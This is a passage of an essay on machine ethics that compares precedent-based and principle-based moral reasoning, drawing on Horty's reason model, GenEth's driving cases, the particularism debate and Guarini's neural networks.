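Mullins illustrates distinguishing with a case about an airline. A court has held that the airline did not discriminate when it refused to carry a passenger's pet crocodile, because the animal was a safety or hygiene risk even on a leash or in a cage. Another passenger then wants to bring a dog that poses a similar risk. The court may find for her on the ground that the dog is her assistance animal, but not on the ground that it is on a leash, since the earlier court ranked that reason below the risk.

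How much a decision settles depends on the wording of its reason. If the committee keeps the truth from Petra because of distress alone, it must do the same for a later patient who has asked, faces the same distress and has no family. If it cites both distress and the family's objection, that patient's case stays open. Likewise, if it had told Nora because she asked *and* had a treatment to choose, it could have decided either way about Omar. *Modelling and Explaining Legal Case-based Reasoners through Classifiers* (2022) accordingly treats the result model as the version of the reason model in which the stated reason includes every factor favouring the outcome.

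The committee cited only Nora's request, so it in effect decided cases like Omar's before it met him. This small generalisation is only as reliable as the committee's judgement about a patient it had to imagine. But it is much less than a principle in the Andersons' sense, because the committee has ranked requests above family objections without taking any view about distress. It can leave that question until it considers Petra's case.

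### Adding exceptions to a rule

Many legal theorists share Levi's view that courts change their rules as they apply them. Joseph Raz, developing work by A. W. B. Simpson, argued that a later court may modify a rule only by narrowing it, and only if the narrower rule still gives the original result in the original case. Horty formalised this account in *Constraint and Freedom in the Common Law* and proved it equivalent to the reason model. *Vertical Precedents in Formal Models of Precedential Constraint* explains that, on Horty's argument, the two models permit exactly the same decisions, although he finds the reason model more illuminating.

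The hospital cases show why. The decision about Nora can be written as the rule "disclose if the patient asks". To keep the truth from Omar, the committee would have to add "unless the family objects". But Nora's family objected too, so the narrower rule would no longer support telling her. The committee can keep the truth from Petra by adding "unless the news would cause severe distress", because that rule still supports telling Nora.

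In general, an exception changes the original verdict exactly when it names a reason that was already present in the original case. The original decision ranked these reasons below the reason it relied on. The test for rules and the test for rankings therefore block the same decisions.

The equivalence makes the dispute about whether judging by precedent already needs a principle somewhat less important. Someone who thinks the committee follows a rule and someone who thinks it follows a ranking can agree about everything it is allowed to do. But the rule is modest, since anybody who meets a new opposing factor may add an exception to it, and the committee cannot learn from the rule in advance which exceptions are good.

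A committee could also narrow the rule to "disclose if the patient asks and has a treatment to choose". This still gives the right result for Nora, and it would allow the committee to keep the truth from Omar. Horty's version does not permit this change, because a later court can only make exceptions for reasons present in the new case, and this exception relies on the absence of a treatment for Omar to choose. Mullins points out that real courts do narrow rules this way, which he calls *restrictive reinterpretation*. He shows that if the reason model allows it without limit, the model becomes equivalent to the result model, and the stated reason no longer constrains later courts.

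His solution is to treat restrictive reinterpretation as a constrained way of overruling a precedent, which needs a different justification from distinguishing it. This suits moral reasoning well. If the committee's members realise that they would have hesitated over Nora without the treatment choice, they should say that their first explanation was too broad and recognise that they are correcting it. If they rewrote their reasons whenever those became inconvenient, they would not be committed to any of them.

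### Norms for a robot childminder

Ilaria Canavotto and John Horty propose building machine ethics on this model. *Piecemeal knowledge acquisition for computational normative reasoning* (Canavotto 2023) describes the approach as a hybrid based on decision-making under precedent in the common law. Different people can help build up a body of norms by deciding particular situations as they arise. One possible application is a robot childminder.

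Suppose a mother tells the robot to let her daughter stay up because it is Friday, although the girl has not finished her reading. The robot can record that Friday outranks unfinished reading. The next Friday, the girl has unfinished reading again, but also a fever. No earlier decision covers fevers, so the robot can recognize that no precedent binds it and ask a parent. Nobody had to write a complete bedtime rule beforehand, and the parents can read every ranking alongside the decision it came from.

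The parents' descriptions can also be more structured than a list of factors. *The Importance of Intermediate Factors* (Canavotto and Horty, 2023) gives an example with two parents, Jo and Jack. Emma has folded her clothes but thrown her toys on the floor, and has handed in her homework but been inattentive in class. Jo decides that Emma tidied her room and so behaved at home, but misbehaved at school. Jo gives her ice cream because good behaviour at home matters more. Then Max, who has made his bed but interrupted his teacher, asks Jack for ice cream.

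Emma and Max have no basic factor in common. If Jack looks only at those factors, he learns that folded clothes outweigh thrown toys and inattention, and he can still refuse Max. If he also respects Jo's intermediate judgements, he must give Max ice cream, because Max, like Emma, behaved at home and misbehaved at school. In the hospital cases, fear of needles and fear of tablets are likewise different basic factors, but each makes a refusal less than fully autonomous.

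A flat list can also constrain people too much. Suppose Jo finds that a girl behaved at school, on the grounds that handing in her homework made up for being inattentive. Jo then gives her ice cream for folding her clothes. Without the intermediate steps, the decision ranks folded clothes above inattention. Jack would then have to give ice cream to an inattentive boy who folded his clothes but did no homework, even though the girl's inattention was outweighed by her homework and not by her folded clothes.

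Trevor Bench-Capon, who works on artificial intelligence and law, objects that intermediate factors are tools used by people who build legal programs and are not part of the law. Canavotto and Horty accept that he may be right about the legal fields he discusses, but they want to understand normative reasoning more generally. His objection has little force in ethics, because people constantly use ideas such as autonomy and harm to connect the details of a case to a verdict.

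A more serious difficulty is that the ranking depends on who decides first. If Jack had met a child like Emma before Jo did, he might have ranked school above home, and Jo would have had to follow him. Horty defends precedent partly as a means of social coordination, through which courts gradually build a shared ranking of reasons. Coordination is a good reason for two parents to follow each other's decisions, but it does not show that the shared ranking is right.

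The proposal is still at an early stage, and Canavotto presented it with open questions. Others have taken it up. Thoelke (2024), in *Towards a generalized Reason model*, considers the reason model a suitable basis for a hybrid of hand-written norms and norms learned from data. The Vienna research funder WWTF supports a project led by Agata Ciabattoni, Horty and Cristinel Mateis that aims to translate large collections of norms, such as traffic regulations, into a form machines can use, and to derive complex norms from simple decisions.

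### A driver who is not looking

The six driving cases from *GenEth* give verdicts and numbers but no stated reasons. Even with reasons, the numbers would cause a problem. When Horty extended his model to features that come in degrees, he found that it collapsed into a fortiori reasoning, because any weaker degree can serve as a new reason for the other side. Suppose a doctor gave a patient morphine because his pain was 7 out of 10. She could distinguish a patient with pain of 6 on the ground that his pain is "no more than 6", which was not true of the first patient. *Modifying the reason model* (2020) proposes a repair. Prakken (2021), in *A formal analysis of some factor- and precedent-based accounts of precedential constraint*, criticises Horty's extension and offers an alternative.

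A fortiori reasoning requires only verdicts and degrees, so it suits the driving cases as they stand. The calculations from here on do not come from any published paper, but readers can check them against the differentials and clauses that Anderson and Anderson print.

Suppose a driver is not looking and will hit an object in the lane ahead. The next lane is clear, nobody is at risk of injury, and the car can take control and steer round the object. On the five duties, in the order collision, lane, autonomy, speed and harm, taking control scores (1, −1, −1, 0, 0) and leaving the driver alone scores (−1, 1, 1, 0, 0). Subtracting the second from the first gives (2, −2, −2, 0, 0). Most people would probably want the car to steer.

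Both actions satisfy GenEth's five-clause principle. Taking control is better on collisions, which satisfies clause 2. Leaving the driver alone is better on lane-keeping, which satisfies clause 1, and it also satisfies clause 5, which has no condition about collisions. The principle therefore doesn't determine which action the car should take.

A fortiori reasoning gives no answer in this case. In each of the six settled cases, the better action does at least as well as the other on both collisions and lane-keeping. Here, each action does worse than the other on one of the two, so neither is as strong as the better action in any precedent.

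A program that copies the verdict of the nearest case does give an answer. Such a program usually measures distance by squaring the difference on each duty, adding the squares and taking the square root. For the cases to be comparable, each must be written as "taking control minus leaving the driver alone", so Cases 1 and 3 need their signs reversed. The table gives the sums of squares.

| Case | Better action | Sum of squares | Sum with collisions counted six times |
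|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Leave alone | 4 + 4 = 8 | 28 |
| 2 | Take control | 4 + 16 = 20 | 40 |
| 3 | Leave alone | 4 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 16 | 36 |
| 4 | Take control | 1 + 4 + 16 = 21 | 26 |
| 5 | Take control | 4 + 4 + 16 = 24 | 44 |
| 6 | Take control | 4 + 4 + 4 = 12 | 32 |

Case 1 is nearest, at a distance of √8 (about 2.8), so the program leaves the driver in control and the car hits the object. If squared differences on collisions count six times as much, Case 4 becomes nearest and the program takes control. The nearest case changes from Case 1 to Case 4 at a weight of 5⅓.

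Case 4 gains from the extra weight because it is the only settled case in which the two actions differ on collisions. It is 1 away from the new case on that duty, while every other case is 2 away. But in Case 4 the car took control because a vehicle close behind was about to run into it, and four points of harm were at stake. In the new case nobody is in danger. The weighted program reaches the verdict most people would want, but it relies on a precedent that was probably decided for a different reason.

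The plain measure goes wrong because it does not account for why the verdict in Case 1 was right. That driver had seen the object and was already moving into a clear lane, so taking control would have achieved nothing. A casuist would notice at once that the inattentive driver has done neither. The program counts this difference as a gap of 2 on one duty and gives it the same weight as a gap of 2 on any other.

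Plain distance does badly even on the six cases themselves. If each case takes the verdict of its nearest neighbour among the other five, only Case 4 comes out right. Case 3 is a tie, and the other four come out wrong. One likely reason is that people choose teaching cases to contrast with each other. Cases 1 and 2, for example, are close neighbours because they differ only on lane-keeping, but that difference changes the verdict. On the same test, a fortiori reasoning gets Case 4 right and gives no answer on the other five.

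Distance also has no direction. A driver who weaves 50% less than the one in Case 2 is as far from that case as a driver who weaves 50% more, but the precedent gives a much better reason for taking control from the driver who weaves more.

One way to get a better measure of similarity is to learn it from data, as Paulino-Passos and Toni (2023) do in *Technical Report on the Learning of Case Relevance in Case-Based Reasoning*. In their system a more specific past case can override a less specific one that had the opposite outcome. They first train a decision tree, then use its questions, such as whether a defendant is 21 or younger, as the features that make one case more specific than another.

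They tested the method on the records of 6,172 American defendants. It predicted whether someone would reoffend within two years with 66.3% accuracy, compared with 67.5% for decision trees alone. The result does not concern moral verdicts, since the records show what defendants did, but it does show that case-based reasoning can use rule induction to determine which features are relevant and lose little accuracy. The six driving cases are too few for this approach, because only one of them involves a difference on collisions, and that is not enough to show how much such a difference should count.

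### Every principle that fits contains the precedents

The cautious reading of the six cases is a principle in GenEth's form. A fortiori reasoning extends Case 5 to any two actions whose differentials are at least as high on every duty, which gives the clause "collision ≥ 0, lane ≥ 0, autonomy ≥ −2, speed ≥ 4 and harm ≥ 0". Joining the clauses for all six cases with "or" gives a principle that covers every case and none of their mirror images. The clause for Case 4 is redundant, because taking control does at least as well on every duty there as it does in Case 6. That leaves five clauses, the same number as in GenEth's principle.

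Every principle in GenEth's form that covers the six cases also covers any comparison that follows from them a fortiori. If a principle covers a case, at least one of its clauses has lower bounds no higher than that case's differentials. Any comparison at least as strong as the case also meets those bounds.

GenEth can therefore find a principle for a set of cases only if the cases are consistent a fortiori. If the ethicist had said that the car should leave the driver alone in Case 4, no principle could fit both that verdict and the one in Case 6, because any principle that covers Case 6 would also support taking control in Case 4.

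GenEth's principle therefore goes further beyond the cases than a fortiori reasoning does. On the scales GenEth uses after six cases, differentials run from −4 to 4 for collision, speed and harm, and from −2 to 2 for lane and autonomy. This allows 9,112 different comparisons between two actions. A fortiori reasoning settles 1,645 of them, or 18%. GenEth's principle favours exactly one action in 2,615, or 29%, including all of those 1,645. In the remaining 71%, both actions satisfy the principle. Many of the 9,112 comparisons would never occur on a road, so these percentages don't show how often either method would settle a real dilemma.

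Some of the extra verdicts are sensible, such as preferring an action that is 2 better on speed and otherwise equal, but others are alarming. Suppose a driver keeps to the speed limit while taking a sick passenger to hospital. The car could seize control and speed there, which would be (0, 0, −2, −2, 2) compared with leaving her alone. Under clause 3, seizing control is preferable because it prevents harm, and leaving her alone satisfies no clause. The ethicist said only that the car should not stop a driver who had chosen to speed, and a fortiori reasoning commits nobody to more than that.

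Computer scientists have a general account of this gap. In the late 1970s, Tom Mitchell introduced the *version space*, the set of all rules of a given form that fit the examples so far. A learner can keep track of this set by storing only its most specific and most general rules. If every rule in the set gives the same answer about a new example, the learner can rely on that answer, but if the rules disagree, the examples so far don't determine the answer.

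The most specific principle that fits the driving cases allows only the preferences that follow from them a fortiori. The most general allows every preference except the reverse of those. The principles that fit the cases therefore all agree on exactly the 1,645 comparisons that a fortiori reasoning settles. They disagree about the inattentive driver, where one allows only taking control and another allows only leaving her alone.

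GenEth's principle is close to the general end of this space. Anderson and Anderson intend this, and they call its verdicts on untested cases provisional. But the six cases fit a cautious principle just as well as a permissive one, so the preference for generality must come from the program's designers.

Mitchell later argued that any learner that goes beyond its examples needs some preference of this kind, which he called a *bias*. A fortiori reasoning has a bias too, because it assumes that the five duties are all that matter and that doing better on a duty never counts against an action. A holist about reasons would reject the second assumption. Without these assumptions, the six cases would not settle any other case.

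Precedents settle more if we make stronger assumptions about how reasons work. *Estimating Weights of Reasons Using Metaheuristics* (Alcaraz, Knoks and Streit, 2024) assumes that reasons have weights that combine, as on a pair of scales, and that other considerations can strengthen, weaken or cancel a reason. Its program estimates the weights from settled cases with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies its guesses and keeps the ones that best fit those cases.

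Simple weights fit the six driving cases, but not the four refusals on which Anderson and colleagues trained MedEthEx. For example, if lane-keeping and harm have a weight of 2 and the other duties a weight of 1, the weighted differentials for the inattentive driver add up to −4, so the car should leave the driver alone. If the weight on collisions rises from 1 to 4, all six cases still fit, but the total is 2 and the car should take control. So even someone who is sure that duties add up cannot tell from these cases what the car should do, because none of them involves a conflict between avoiding a collision and staying in lane.

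An ethicist could rule that the car should steer round the object. GenEth would then have to tighten clauses 1 and 5, both of which support leaving the driver alone. The car would have taken control despite the largest possible losses on lane-keeping and autonomy, so any later case would be at least as strong on those two duties. The precedent would therefore cover, a fortiori, every comparison in which one action is at least 2 better on collisions and no worse on speed or harm. With this one addition, a fortiori reasoning would settle 2,587 of the 9,112 comparisons, or 28%, almost as many as GenEth's principle decided after six cases.

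## Whether ethics has a core that can be stated

The calculations about the driving cases depend on the assumption that doing better on a duty never counts against an action. Most people would accept this for preventing harm, but it is less obvious for staying in lane or returning borrowed things, and some philosophers reject it for every feature. If they are right, a principle that fits all the settled cases may still give the wrong answer in the next one.

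The Andersons' core has two parts, the relevant features and the relations between them. Ross believed in something like the first but not the second. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) defines *generalists* as people who think morality is best understood in terms of principles, and *particularists* as those who deny this. It classifies Ross as a generalist about prima facie duties and a particularist about what a person ought to do overall.

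### Learning duties from cases

Ross thought people learn their prima facie duties from cases. Someone first sees that she ought to do a particular thing because she promised to. After several promises, she realises that any promise gives her a reason to keep it. Ross compared her to a child who counts two matches and two more, then two balls and two more, and comes to see that two and two always make four. He called this kind of learning *intuitive induction*.

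In ordinary induction, each new instance makes a generalisation more probable, as when someone who has seen many white swans expects the next one to be white. In intuitive induction, the instances help a person understand a general truth, and once she understands it, more instances do not make her any surer. GenEth relies on ordinary induction, so a new case can always overturn its principle. Ross claimed certainty about the duties themselves, though not about which of two conflicting duties is weightier.

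The comparison with arithmetic is the weak point in this account. Two and two make four whether we count matches or balls, but many things about a promise might stop it from giving anyone a reason to keep it, such as its having been made under threat. So a person who sees that one promise binds her has not yet seen that all promises do.

### The borrowed book

Suppose Ruth borrows a book from Sam, then finds out that he stole it from a library. Borrowing a book normally gives the borrower a reason to return it to the lender. Jonathan Dancy, the best-known particularist, uses an example of this kind to argue that such a reason can disappear. In his view, having borrowed the book from Sam now gives Ruth no reason at all to return it to him, rather than a reason outweighed by a stronger one to take it to the library.

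In other examples, a feature that usually counts in favour of an action, such as pleasure or truthfulness, counts against it. When a boy squashes worms for fun, his pleasure makes the action worse. Levine, in *Jonathan Dancy's particularism*, gives the example of willingly telling a Gestapo agent the truth, which would be regrettable even if the agent only wanted to know the time.

Dancy and others have terms for the ways context affects a reason. The fact that a remark is funny is a reason to make it, but only if the listeners will appreciate it, so a receptive audience is an *enabler*. If the remark would also be offensive, that may be a *defeater*, which removes the reason altogether. A gloomy mood that needs lifting is an *intensifier*, because it makes the humour a stronger reason, and an *attenuator* makes a reason weaker.

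In *Ethics without Principles*, a review of Dancy's book of the same name, Chappell (2005) warns against mistaking the platitude that circumstances matter for particularism. Dancy claims that moral thought does not depend on a supply of principles at all, and he bases this claim on the holism of reasons. If any feature can lose its force or count the other way in a new case, nobody can tell from the settled cases how it will count in the next one. For example, if Ruth followed a principle drawn from ordinary loans, she would return the book she borrowed to the thief who lent it to her.

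### Writing the exceptions into the principle

Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge, who also wrote the encyclopedia entry, reply that holism leaves room for principles. One possible principle is that borrowing something from a person is a reason to return it to him unless he stole it. On this principle, having borrowed the book counts in one case and not in another, as holism requires. McKeever and Ridge find the same structure in Kant, who arguably thought that someone's happiness counts in favour of an action only when the action is consistent with the moral law.

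A particularist can answer that the exceptions never end. The lender might want his knife back to stab someone, or might have died. If every "unless" needs another, no finite principle can cover every case. But holism is only the view that the force of a feature can vary, and it could vary in just three or four ways. To argue against distillation, the particularist therefore needs the further premise that the variations are endless and have no pattern.

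Richard Holton describes a position, *principled particularism*, that includes part of this premise. It holds that some principle explains each moral truth, but no finite set of principles explains them all. He suggests reading "lying is wrong" as "if an action is a lie, and that's it, then it is wrong", where "that's it" means that no other principle overrides this one in the circumstances. Each such principle is short and true, but a complete list of them would be infinite.

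Dancy answers that even if some principle did fit all the cases, holism would make the fit a "cosmic accident". McKeever and Ridge reply that whether the fit is an accident depends on what explains it. They seem to be right about Ruth's case, because a lender can only ask for what he has a right to keep, and Sam had no right to the book. The same explanation covers a lender who found the book on a bus, so it replaces several exceptions with one.

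Some generalists put all the conditions into the reason. Ruth's reason for returning an ordinary book would then be that she borrowed it from its owner, who is alive and doesn't intend to harm anyone with it. A reason this long might always count in favour of returning the book, but it would seldom apply in other cases, and few borrowers have anything so long in mind when they return a book.

Selim Berker objects that particularists have to deny that any finite formula states how reasons combine into a verdict. This makes it hard to say what it means for a feature to "count in favour" of an action, since the feature makes no predictable contribution to the verdict. Dancy thinks that people already understand what favouring is without a definition. This may be true in easy cases, but it does not help two people who disagree about whether a feature favours an action.

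The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* reports a more practical motive for particularism: brilliant philosophers have searched for true moral principles throughout history without finding any that are widely accepted. This failure counts most heavily against a single principle for all of morality. The Andersons look for a principle in a narrow field, such as when a car should take over from its driver, so past failures are less discouraging there.

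Garrett Cullity, in his half of Cullity and Holton's *Particularism and Moral Theory*, discusses a middle position called *weak particularism*, on which some features count for an action in one case and against it in another, while others always count the same way. This seems plausible for the driving cases, where injuring someone is always a reason against an action, while the value of staying in lane depends on what the lane is for. But weak particularists cannot use holism about all reasons to show that some reasons vary, because they think some do not.

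### How anyone could learn the word "wrong"

Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith argued in 2000 that particularists cannot explain how people learn moral words. A child hears adults call a limited number of actions wrong, perhaps a lie, a theft and a kick. She then applies the word to new actions, and other people mostly agree with her. If wrong actions had nothing in common that one could describe in non-moral terms, she could not have learned how to do this from the examples. Jackson, Pettit and Smith conclude that wrong actions must share a pattern.

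Particularists can agree that the child has picked something up but deny that it is a rule. John McDowell holds that a good person knows what to do because experience and upbringing have taught her to see situations in a certain way. Generalists reply that people also follow the rules of grammar without thinking about them. Some philosophers sympathetic to particularism argue, following Wittgenstein, that rules never fully explain how people apply any concept. This defends particularism, but it applies to "chair" as much as to "wrong", so it no longer shows anything special about ethics.

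McKeever and Ridge argue that a wise person makes reliable moral judgements in a full range of new situations, and that this is possible only if a finite number of considerations, enablers and defeaters work in regular ways. The argument is weaker if wise people judge well only in situations fairly close to familiar ones, because there may then be patterns within medicine or within friendship but none that covers all of ethics.

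Dancy suggested in 1999 that artificial neural networks might show how someone could learn right from wrong without moral principles. Such a network consists of simple units that pass numbers to one another. During training, the strengths of the connections change until the network's outputs match a set of examples, and nobody writes a moral rule into it.

### A network trained on killing and letting die

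The philosopher Marcello Guarini built networks of this kind to test Dancy's suggestion. In each case in his 2013 version, Jack kills Jill or allows her to die, or Jill does the same to Jack, from one of six motives and with one or more of eight consequences. The network receives a case one phrase at a time through 8 input units. A layer of 24 "hidden" units combines each phrase with a record of the earlier ones, stored in another 24 units. A single output unit should end at 1 if the action is permissible and at −1 if it is not.

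Guarini trained the network on 59 cases and tested it on another 267. Training worked much better when he gave the network verdicts on the parts of a case as the phrases arrived, instead of one verdict at the end. Some networks learned only this way.

Guarini was most interested in a pair of cases based on Judith Jarvis Thomson's defence of abortion. In her example, kidnappers connect a person to a famous violinist who needs to use her kidneys for nine months, and she may disconnect herself even though he will die. Thomson compares this with ending a pregnancy that resulted from rape. In Guarini's training cases, letting someone die to escape an imposed burden was permissible, but killing someone to escape it was not. The network was trained on four cases of each kind and gave the corresponding verdict in all 33 test cases of each kind.

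Guarini then treated each case's 24 hidden-unit values as a point in a 24-dimensional space and measured how close the cases were to one another. Nobody had given the network information about which cases were similar. He compared one case of killing to escape a burden with the permissible and impermissible groups, using a distance measure that accounts for how widely each group spreads. The case was closer to the permissible group, even though the network classified it as impermissible.

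His explanation is that killing and escaping a burden contribute separately, in opposite directions. The burden outweighs the killing in the hidden units, but the reverse holds at the output. Two further tests favour this explanation over the alternative he considers, that "killing to escape a burden" counts as an indivisible whole. The network classified "Jack kills Jill" as impermissible with nothing added, and escaping a burden as permissible when a meaningless signal replaced the verb. Along the main dimension of the space, killing, revenge and the suffering of innocents generally moved a case one way, while self-defence and the relief of extreme suffering moved it the other way.

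Guarini concludes that the network relies on *contributory standards*, which determine whether a feature counts for or against an action, but not how much. He allows other features to switch a contribution on or off, or change its size, so he is not returning to Ross's list. For instance, planning a killing in advance makes a bank robbery worse, but careful planning in a just war may make the killing less bad by limiting it. He thinks the truth may lie between thoroughgoing particularism and generalism.

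This evidence counts against the view that cases are indivisible wholes, but Dancy's holism is more moderate. He claims that a feature can count for an act in one case and against it in another, and the features Guarini mentions, such as revenge and relieving extreme suffering, mostly count the same way wherever they occur. A network trained on cases without such reversals has nothing from which to learn them. Training on parts of cases may also have led the network to give each phrase a separate effect.

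Changing a verdict was harder for the networks than reaching one. Guarini wrote in 2006 about using contrast cases to test and revise classifications. Pontier and Hoorn (2012), in *Toward machines that behave ethically better than humans do*, report that his network gave plausible answers to new dilemmas, but that reclassifying cases remained difficult because the network could not reflect and did not represent its reasons explicitly. Guarini therefore concluded that casuistry alone is not enough. A reader who notices how close the two burden cases are may change her mind about one of them, as Thomson hoped. The 2013 network also contained information about how close the cases were, but it only classified cases and had no way to use that information to reconsider a verdict.

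The networks partly support both sides of the argument about learning. A network can learn from a few dozen examples without anyone stating a principle, as Dancy suggested, but what it learns is still a finite pattern. If every unit that stores earlier phrases feeds every hidden unit, Guarini's description implies 8 × 24 + 24 × 24 + 24 = 792 connections, whose strengths fix the network's verdict on every case it can receive. Jackson, Pettit and Smith can therefore be right that there is a pattern even if the Andersons are wrong that ethics has a core that can be distilled, because a list of 792 connection strengths is too long to count as a distillation.

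In *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition*, Guarini (2010) calls a standard *surveyable* if it is short and simple enough for people to reason with. He notes that a computer may be able to use a much longer one. For example, the operating system Debian 4.0 has over 200 million lines of code, which he estimates would fill about 1,000 large volumes. He accepts that the principle the Andersons learned from cases of refused treatment is surveyable, but adds that it covers a very limited domain.

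### Features that interact and features that reverse

James Rachels also made a well-known argument about killing and letting die. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath for an inheritance. Jones means to do the same, but the boy slips and hits his head, and Jones watches him drown. Smith and Jones seem equally bad, so Rachels concluded that the difference between killing and letting die does not matter in itself.

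Shelly Kagan objected in 1988 that arguments of this kind rest on what he called the *additive fallacy*, the assumption that each feature adds a fixed amount to the moral status of an action, so that a feature that makes no difference in one pair of cases makes none anywhere. But features might combine in other ways. Suppose the badness of causing pain is the amount of pain multiplied by how unwilling the victim is, on a scale from 0 to 1. Someone who compared two tattoos on fully willing customers would find that the more painful one was no worse, and might wrongly conclude that extra pain never makes an action worse.

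This example involves *interaction*, because the importance of pain depends on consent, but not *reversal*, because multiplying by a number between 0 and 1 never turns a point against an action into a point in its favour. Reversal would require a negative number, as when the boy's pleasure in squashing worms makes the action worse. Many examples that make additive theories look too simple show only interaction, so they do not support Dancy's stronger claim.

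Verdicts alone may not show whether duties interact. A weighted sum fits the verdicts in the hospital cases if respecting a fully autonomous decision scores high enough, even though harm justifies pressing a patient again only when the refusal is not fully autonomous, which looks like interaction. Pontier and Hoorn matched the ethicists' answers with weights of 1 for autonomy, 0.74 for non-maleficence and 0.52 for beneficence, plus a bonus of 2 for any action that respects a fully autonomous decision. Without the bonus, pressing the religious patient again scores 0.76 and accepting his decision scores about −0.3, so their program would have pressed him. The bonus raises the score for accepting to about 1.7. It depends only on autonomy, so the total is still a sum of separate scores for each duty.

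GenEth can represent interaction but not reversal. Its clauses set only lower bounds, so improving a preferable action on some duty can never make it stop being preferable. Conversely, on GenEth's whole-number scales, any pattern of preferences with this property can be written as clauses, one for each weakest combination of differentials that is enough to make an action preferable. The driving principle's clause about speed shows a simple interaction, since keeping to the limit is a sufficient reason to prefer an action only if the action does not do much worse on harm.

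Ruth's book is an example of a reversal. Suppose an ethicist enters a single duty, to return what one borrowed to the person who lent it. Returning the book to Sam scores 1, and taking it to the library scores −1. If the book is stolen, taking it to the library is the better choice, and the differential between that and returning it to Sam is −2. The differential for the opposite choice is 2, and any lower bound that admits −2 also admits 2. Any principle that covers this case therefore covers its opposite too. A wider scale would not help, because the same is true of −4 and 4.

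Adding "the book is stolen" as a feature wouldn't help either. The book is stolen whichever action Ruth chooses, so both actions get the same score and the differential is 0. Many enablers and defeaters are facts about the situation rather than about one of the actions, so their differentials are also 0 and GenEth's cases don't capture them.

The ethicist has to redescribe the feature as something one action does and the other does not. She could add a duty not to hand stolen goods to a thief. The ordinary loan then gives (2, 0) and the stolen book gives (−2, 2), and two clauses fit both cases:

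- at least 1 on the new duty;
- at least −1 on each duty.

This gets the verdicts right, but it represents Ruth's debt to Sam as outweighed, whereas Dancy says it has disappeared. The difference could matter if the library were far away, because a debt that still had some weight might combine with the inconvenience to decide the case in Sam's favour.

She could replace the first duty with a duty to return things to whoever has a right to them. It counts the same way in both cases and is probably closer to what people care about. But someone now has to judge who has a right to the book before the program can start. *Moral Generalism and Moral Particularism* describes the extreme version of this problem. If "murder" means wrongful killing, then "murder is always wrong" is true but uninformative, and particularists can accept it.

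Redescribing a feature can be legitimate. During roadworks in some European countries, temporary yellow lines override the white ones. A car that keeps between the white lines on an empty road would satisfy the driving principle's clause about staying in lane, although it ought to follow the yellow ones. An ethicist can correct this by redefining the feature as staying in the lane in force, which an engineer can specify without making a moral judgement. A redescribed feature belongs in a distilled core if people can recognise it without first deciding what ought to be done.

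### What a good fit proves

When two cases have the same scores but opposite verdicts, the ethicist using GenEth can add a feature or widen a scale. Anderson and Anderson reason that if both verdicts are correct, the cases must differ in some feature or in the degree of one. This assumes *supervenience*, the idea that two situations cannot differ morally without differing in some other way. Particularists generally accept supervenience but deny that the differences amount to a principle, since a complete list of them would be enormously long and mostly irrelevant. That an ethicist can always find another difference is therefore no evidence against particularism.

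Without the freedom to add features, a principle in GenEth's form can fit only some sets of verdicts. If the scores in the six driving cases stay the same but the verdicts can vary, there are 2⁶ = 64 possible sets, and such a principle can fit only 18 of them. For example, it cannot fit a set in which the car should take control in Case 1, because taking control there does worse on autonomy and no better on anything else. Nor can it fit a set in which the car should stop the driver hurrying to hospital but leave the reckless driver alone. A random set of verdicts would have about a 28% chance of fitting, so the Andersons' success with the six cases is only weak evidence that the verdicts are orderly.

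Suppose the ethicist may add one feature after seeing the verdicts and score it as she likes. If she gives 1 to the better action in every case and −1 to the worse, the single clause "at least 1 on the new feature" fits all 64 sets, including any that she produced by tossing coins. No honest ethicist would add such a feature, but one who adds a plausible feature whenever two verdicts conflict may gradually get the same result, and will find it much harder to notice. Statisticians call this *overfitting*. The principle fits the peculiarities of the cases it came from, so it does badly on new ones.

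Settling the features first would give better evidence. One group could score the actions on an agreed list of features without knowing the verdicts, while another group judged the same cases without seeing the scores. A principle learned from some of the cases would then have to predict the verdicts on the rest. If it did well, this could not be because the ethicist had adjusted the features to fit the verdicts.

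It would also help to count how many new features an ethicist needs as the cases accumulate. If a field has a core, she should need many at first and then hardly any. In the driving example, the first case introduced three features, the third introduced two more, and the last three needed at most wider scales. This is some evidence of a core, but it is weakened because the Andersons had listed all five features before they presented the cases. In their dialogue about reminding patients to take medicine, the final case still required a new duty. Neither example has enough cases to show whether the need for new features tapers off.

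Whether a feature always counts in the same direction needs a separate test. A researcher could vary one feature, such as how well a car keeps to its lane, while holding the other listed features constant. The researcher would need to repeat this in many different situations because, as Kagan's objection explains, one pair of cases would not be enough. If better lane-keeping ever made an action worse, GenEth's format would be wrong for that feature as described. A particularist would expect more reversals as the situations became stranger, perhaps in an evacuation or behind a police roadblock. If reversals appeared only in situations that a car is very unlikely to meet, Dancy could still be right about morality as a whole, and the Andersons could still have a usable principle for driving.

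## What tests of cases against generalisations have found

Few researchers have tested the two methods on the same problems. The Ethical Turing Test included no case-based program, and the evaluations of Truth-Teller and SIROCCO included no program that learned rules. The tests that do compare cases with something more general use different measures of success. Most measure agreement with human judgements, such as the majority view of participants in an experiment or the past decisions of an online community, and one measures compliance with a safety policy. None can measure whether a verdict is correct, because the only available answer keys are themselves someone's verdicts.

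### Rules and analogies in MoralDM

The closest comparison grew out of MoralDM, a program built to reproduce what people say about moral dilemmas (Dehghani, Tomai and colleagues, 2008, *An Integrated Reasoning Approach to Moral Decision-Making*). In one dilemma, a convoy is taking food to a refugee camp during a famine. Diverting it to a second camp would save 1,000 people there, but 100 people at the first camp would die. Participants in the original psychology study tended not to divert the convoy.

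MoralDM decides in two ways. It applies hand-written rules about *sacred values*, which are things, such as human life, that people refuse to trade for other goods. If a choice involves a sacred value, the rules favour doing nothing unless the difference in outcomes is very large. The program also compares the dilemma with every solved dilemma in its memory and takes the choice that most of the similar ones support. When the two methods disagree, the program follows the rules.

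On twelve dilemmas, the rules alone matched the participants' choice in eight, while analogy alone and the two combined each matched it in eleven. The rules failed on a dilemma about Israeli settlements, for instance, because nobody had written a rule that treats land as a sacred value. In cases like this, the program could still answer by analogy with other dilemmas, such as one about a nature reserve.

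This result seems to favour cases, but it is weak evidence about rule induction because MoralDM used rules that people had written, not rules it had learned. The dilemmas may also have been too easy. Joseph Blass and Kenneth Forbus, who later extended the program, noted that the expected answer in most of the dilemmas available to them was to do nothing. A program that always recommended inaction would answer all of those dilemmas correctly.

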